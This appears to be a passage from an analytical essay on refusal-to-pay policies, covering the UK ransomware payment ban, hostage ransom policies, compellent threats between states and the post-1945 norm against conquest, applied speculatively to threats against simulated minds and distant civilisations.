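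On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would go ahead with the ban. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will cover hospitals, schools, councils and infrastructure such as power stations, and that the government will put it into the National Security Bill. It gives no start date or penalty for paying. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks, but the government appears to have dropped its plan to check payments in advance.

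The British government doesn't intend to publish a list of the infrastructure companies covered by the ban on ransomware payments. Attackers can recognise a hospital or a school, but they may not know whether the ban covers a particular transport or energy company. A government spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

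Attackers who know about the ban may still ignore it, because attacks can cost little compared with the ransom. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, whether or not the victim pays, and the ransom is $500,000. The attack is then profitable on average if the chance of payment is above 2 percent. If 30 percent of victims would normally pay, and the ban covers a third of them, the chance of payment falls to 20 percent when attackers can't tell which victims are covered. That is still ten times what they need. If they can tell, they have a reason to attack victims the ban doesn't cover.

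The harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision. A ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed a patient's test result, contributed to that patient's death and harmed dozens of others. Ransomware negotiators quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* warned that some attackers might respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats. Other attackers want to steal data or cause disruption for political reasons, so they would attack even if nobody paid.

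Britain will find it hard to measure the results. The government admits that it lacks a comprehensive picture of ransomware attacks, so it has no reliable baseline for how many occur or what share of victims pay. Martin reports that organisations will have to notify the government within 72 hours of discovering an attack and report again after 28 days. But small organisations won't have to report, and a rise in recorded attacks after the law takes effect could reflect better reporting rather than more attacks.

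### Why the effects are hard to measure

Secret payments distort the evidence about kidnapping too. In 2014, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after 22 months, following negotiations by Qatar. Everyone involved denied that anyone had paid a ransom. If someone did pay in cases like this, the records make refusing to pay look safer than it is, because they list hostages freed after a payment as freed without one.

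Researchers also rarely know how many people of each nationality were in each area, so they usually can't tell whether kidnappers prefer some nationalities. More French hostages in West Africa may mean that kidnappers prefer French citizens, or only that more French people work there. The records of kidnappings are also incomplete. In Loertscher and Milton's data, unknown groups took 406 of the 1,485 victims. Governments and families often ask the press to keep quiet until a hostage is free, and some victims wait years before speaking about their captivity.

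A database that Jenkins uses lists only 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. Even if kidnappings happened independently, chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about three, so the effect of a policy that prevented two kidnappings a year would be valuable but very hard to detect.

Governments also tend to change their policies when much else is changing. The United States followed its no-payment policy more strictly after September 2001, while it was also sending many Americans to Afghanistan and Iraq and giving jihadists new reasons to attack them. Brandt and colleagues' model can allow for sudden changes in the rate of kidnapping, but it can't show what would have happened if the United States had fought the same wars and paid ransoms.

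### From hostages to threats of vast suffering

American hostages often have several possible payers, including families, employers and other governments, so a kidnapper can still hope for payment if one party refuses. Someone who threatened to torment simulated minds would have a similar advantage, because the threat would put pressure on everyone who cares about those minds. Even if the richest target visibly refused, one compassionate party willing to give in could make the threat worthwhile.

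The other lesson that seems to carry over is that a refusal policy does little against threateners who never check whom they are threatening. A gang that seizes an unidentified foreigner is much like someone who creates victims first and looks for a buyer later. A threatener who studies one particular target is more likely to learn of its policy. An AI system whose code others can inspect could also refuse much more credibly than a government that has secretly traded arms for hostages. The record therefore provides little evidence of how well a fully verified commitment would work.

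Kidnappers have to find their victims, hold them and avoid the police. Companies can bring staff home and states can arrest kidnappers, and these measures have probably done more to reduce kidnapping than refusing to pay. But a threatener with enough computing power could create new victims whenever it liked, and there might be no authority able to stop it.

A government can also learn from even a terrible mistake in one kidnapping and change its policy before the next. A kidnapper can threaten at most the lives of his hostages. The American and British governments have kept refusing to pay while some of their citizens died, but we can't infer from this whether they would, or should, keep refusing if one refusal could lead to the torture of millions.

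## What the norm of non-intervention has done among states

No authority above governments can arrest a government that threatens its neighbours, the way police can arrest a kidnapper. States still have a norm against interfering with one another, and it is the best-documented norm of this kind among powers with no ruler above them.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) prohibits member states from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic matters, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations also forbids economic and political coercion.

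In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion to influence choices a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States had breached this rule by training, arming and financing the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Its trade embargo and cuts in aid did not breach the rule, and neither would humanitarian aid that went to everyone in need.

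This is closer to a no-coercion rule than to a hands-off rule, because it restrains the threatener and leaves the target free to give in. But the law is also meant to deprive threateners of what they gain. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawful force or the threat of it, and the 1970 declaration denies legal recognition to territory taken that way.

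### How often threats between states succeed

States have kept making threats despite the norm. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) compiles 210 cases, about 2.5 a year, in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. Political scientists call these compellent threats, as opposed to deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are. More than half involved territory. The target fully complied in 87 cases, or 41 percent.

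If partial compliance is worth nothing, a threat with those odds benefits the threatener on average when the loss from carrying it out would be less than about 70 percent of the gain from success. The odds varied a good deal with who made the threat and how.

| Threatener | Number of threats | Target fully complied |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
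| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 13% |

Threats were more likely to succeed when the threatener visibly mobilised, as the theory of credible threats predicts. More surprisingly, threats from strong states succeeded less often than threats from weak ones. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a target that gives in gets a reputation for doing so, and that strong threateners tend to underestimate how much the target cares about this. They could compensate the target by demanding less or offering something in return, but they offer too little.

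Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's demand for Finnish territory in 1939. Finland refused, suffered heavy losses in the war that followed and gave up more land than the Soviet Union had first demanded, but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet military bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) tested a related idea on more than 200 threats and found that states give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges.

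Strong states may also make more threats that are unlikely to work. By the earlier break-even formula, a state that would lose only a fifth of the possible gain by carrying out its threat breaks even at a 17 percent chance of success, while one that would lose as much as it stood to gain needs 50 percent. The weaker state will therefore make fewer threats, and a larger share of them will succeed. Sechser's data leave out implicit demands, so they miss cases where a small country gives a powerful neighbour what it wants before being asked. They also include threats by states that wanted a refusal as an excuse for war.

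Researchers disagree about how much nuclear weapons help threats succeed. *Standoffs*, a book chapter that also examines more than 200 threats, finds that nuclear states have no more success than others, even against opponents with weaker arsenals. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 percent of the time, mostly under conditions their theory predicts.

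Even a threatener that reliably follows through can meet many refusals. According to War on the Rocks, the United States carried out every compellent threat that failed in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet most of its threats after the Cold War still failed. This supports the idea that targets can hold out, but gives less support to the idea that holding out prevents harm, since the United States attacked or punished the targets that refused.

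### How conquest changed after 1945

Between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory without asking 112 times but got the owner to hand it over through public threats only 13 times, according to figures by the political scientist Dan Altman in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* A refusal policy does nothing against such seizures, because the victim never receives a demand to refuse.

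Conquest of entire countries has become much rarer. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, studies "state death", when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. At the same rate per state, the world would now lose about one a year. Since 1945 there have been only a few cases, such as North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975. Fazal also counts some occupations as state deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

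Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common after 1945 than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area with few inhabitants and no garrison, and tried to avoid a war. These seizures can still lead to war. Altman's later book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), finds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

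### Whether the norm deserves the credit

Much else changed after 1945. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, and growing trade let countries buy resources they might once have seized. Alliances with the superpowers protected many smaller states. Nationalist resistance can make conquest unprofitable. Fazal notes that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later reappeared.

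Nuclear weapons, trade and alliances don't fully explain the decline. Most states have no nuclear weapons, yet few of them have tried to absorb a neighbour. Trade didn't protect African and Asian states in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Those that had commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to disappear than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted the same powers' embassies and consulates. Alliances can deter outsiders, but they don't explain why a dominant ally doesn't take its partners' territory.

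What invaders did after winning is better evidence for the norm. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government, but claimed no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed some disputed islands. Fear of nuclear war might have prevented these invasions, but it is harder to see why it would have stopped the winners from taking territory. Perhaps a puppet government was cheaper to run than a conquered province. Either way, the norm did little to protect the independence of the invaded countries.

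Altman doubts that the norm did much. If states had come to think it wrong to take territory, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. Seizures of small places that were unlikely to provoke war did not decline, so he concludes that states were avoiding war rather than respecting borders. The norm could still matter if other states punish large violations and overlook small ones. Such a norm would do little about a threatener who could create vast numbers of suffering minds in one building.

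Other research is more favourable to the norm. Gleditsch describes a book by the political scientist Lemke that covers recognised states since 1810 as well as groups that control territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. Lemke's findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than the idea that only power counts. The norm after 1945 appears to have reduced the death rate more for unrecognised groups than for sovereign states, even though the law protects sovereign states most clearly.

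American power may explain some of the restraint. Fazal, in *State Death*, credits the United States with imposing the norm and warns that a change in its power or preferences could bring conquest back. If so, part of the apparent norm is closer to domination. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, challenges the view that the norm began after the Second World War, pointing to restraint about conquest among nineteenth-century empires. The same empires conquered much of the world. Britain signed treaties with Indian states but never set up diplomatic missions there, and Fazal notes that this slight often preceded an invasion. Powerful civilisations could similarly respect one another's domains while taking whatever they liked from those they didn't count as equals.

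### Whether the norm is weakening

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the most serious test of the norm since 1945, because Russia appeared to want the whole country. When Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out. Ukraine's supporters instead imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons, since fighting Russia directly would have risked nuclear war.

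In 2022 Fazal thought other countries could still save the norm. By March 2025, in an essay excerpted in RealClearWorld as *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she called it a crumbling pillar of the international order. She warned that others would be more tempted by conquest if Russia kept Ukrainian territory, especially with international recognition. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, are also worried, partly because President Trump has threatened to use force to gain territory. Such a threat may do more damage when it comes from the state that did most to uphold the norm than when it comes from one that never supported it.

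*The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World* (Manulak, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, is more hopeful. It argues that having several great powers may help the UN overcome obstacles that have kept it from providing collective security. This is a prediction, whereas the pessimists can point to violations that have already happened. But a few shocking violations don't establish a trend, and if Altman is right that the norm never prevented small conquests, there was less restraint to lose than the pessimists suppose. The greater danger is that states will again become willing to fight large wars for territory.

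### When a government harms its own people

A norm that protects borders also protects governments from outsiders who want to stop their abuses, and it can even make abuses easier. Fazal cites research by Boaz Atzili showing that when borders are secure, the rulers of weak states don't have to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, didn't need a strong army to protect its borders, so he could concentrate on enriching himself.

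In 1994, the Security Council cut its peacekeeping force in Rwanda soon after the start of a genocide that killed at least half a million people in about 100 days. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop attacks on Albanians in Kosovo, without the Council's permission. An independent commission later called that campaign illegal but legitimate.

At a UN summit in 2005, governments accepted a "responsibility to protect". Each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If it manifestly fails, others are to act collectively through the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto the use of force. The Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya in 2011. NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow the government, and Russia and China later cited Libya when they opposed action in Syria.

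In 1859 John Stuart Mill argued against intervention on the grounds that a people that wins its own freedom will be able to keep it, whereas one that receives it from a foreign army will probably lose it. This is a reason not to overthrow a dictator on his subjects' behalf, but it has little force during a massacre, because the people killed can't win their freedom later. It has no force for simulated minds that can't resist.

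The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón argues that states have rights only because they protect the rights of individuals, so a government that slaughters its people can't appeal to sovereignty to keep rescuers out. Even if he is right, somebody has to decide when a government has forfeited its protection, and an aggressor can claim that it has, as President Putin did in 2022 when he said that Russia was invading Ukraine to stop a genocide.

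The exception may also encourage suffering. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the prospect of outside help led vulnerable groups in Bosnia and Kosovo to rebel, even though they expected the government to retaliate against civilians. Critics doubt that this explains many rebellions, but any compassionate target of threats faces the same problem, because its willingness to help can encourage others to provoke suffering.

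In *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion*, Moses thinks the liberal international order collapsed because the norm against conquest conflicted with the norm of preventing atrocities. The first requires states to respect borders, but the second can require them to send in troops.

### States and distant civilisations

States deal with one another constantly, so a state that breaks the rules risks losing trade, allies and goodwill. Civilisations that meet once or never have less reason for restraint. They also have less to fight about, since most threats between states involve territory and these civilisations share no border. But if Sechser's finding about states applies to civilisations, a target that expects only one threat will give in more easily.

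A rule against coercion is also harder to enforce when the parties cannot easily see what others are doing. Satellites and reporters can reveal within hours that an army has crossed a border, but news of an attack on a distant civilisation might take centuries to arrive, and outsiders might never learn about minds suffering inside a computer. However, a threatener still has to reveal its victims to gain anything from them.

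Belonging to one species helps people agree on rules. In February 2022, Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council that African countries had agreed to settle for the borders they inherited. Humans can all recognise a line on a map and know what a war over it would be like, whereas minds that evolved separately might not agree on what a border is. But a common history also gives people reasons to interfere. Putin claimed that Russia had created modern Ukraine, and no civilisation could say that about one it had never met. Civilisations that had never met might also feel less sympathy for each other's victims, which would make them harder to extort and less likely to help.

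Distance probably makes the most difference to punishment. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait less than seven months after the invasion. Between distant civilisations, a response could take centuries, and the earlier calculation showed how much deterrence a penalty can lose in that time. Attacks would be just as slow, so distance would protect civilisations from invasion even without a norm, but it would not protect the minds a threatener creates at home. Russia's nuclear weapons shielded it from the kind of response Iraq faced, and distance might shield a threatener light years from its nearest neighbour without such weapons.
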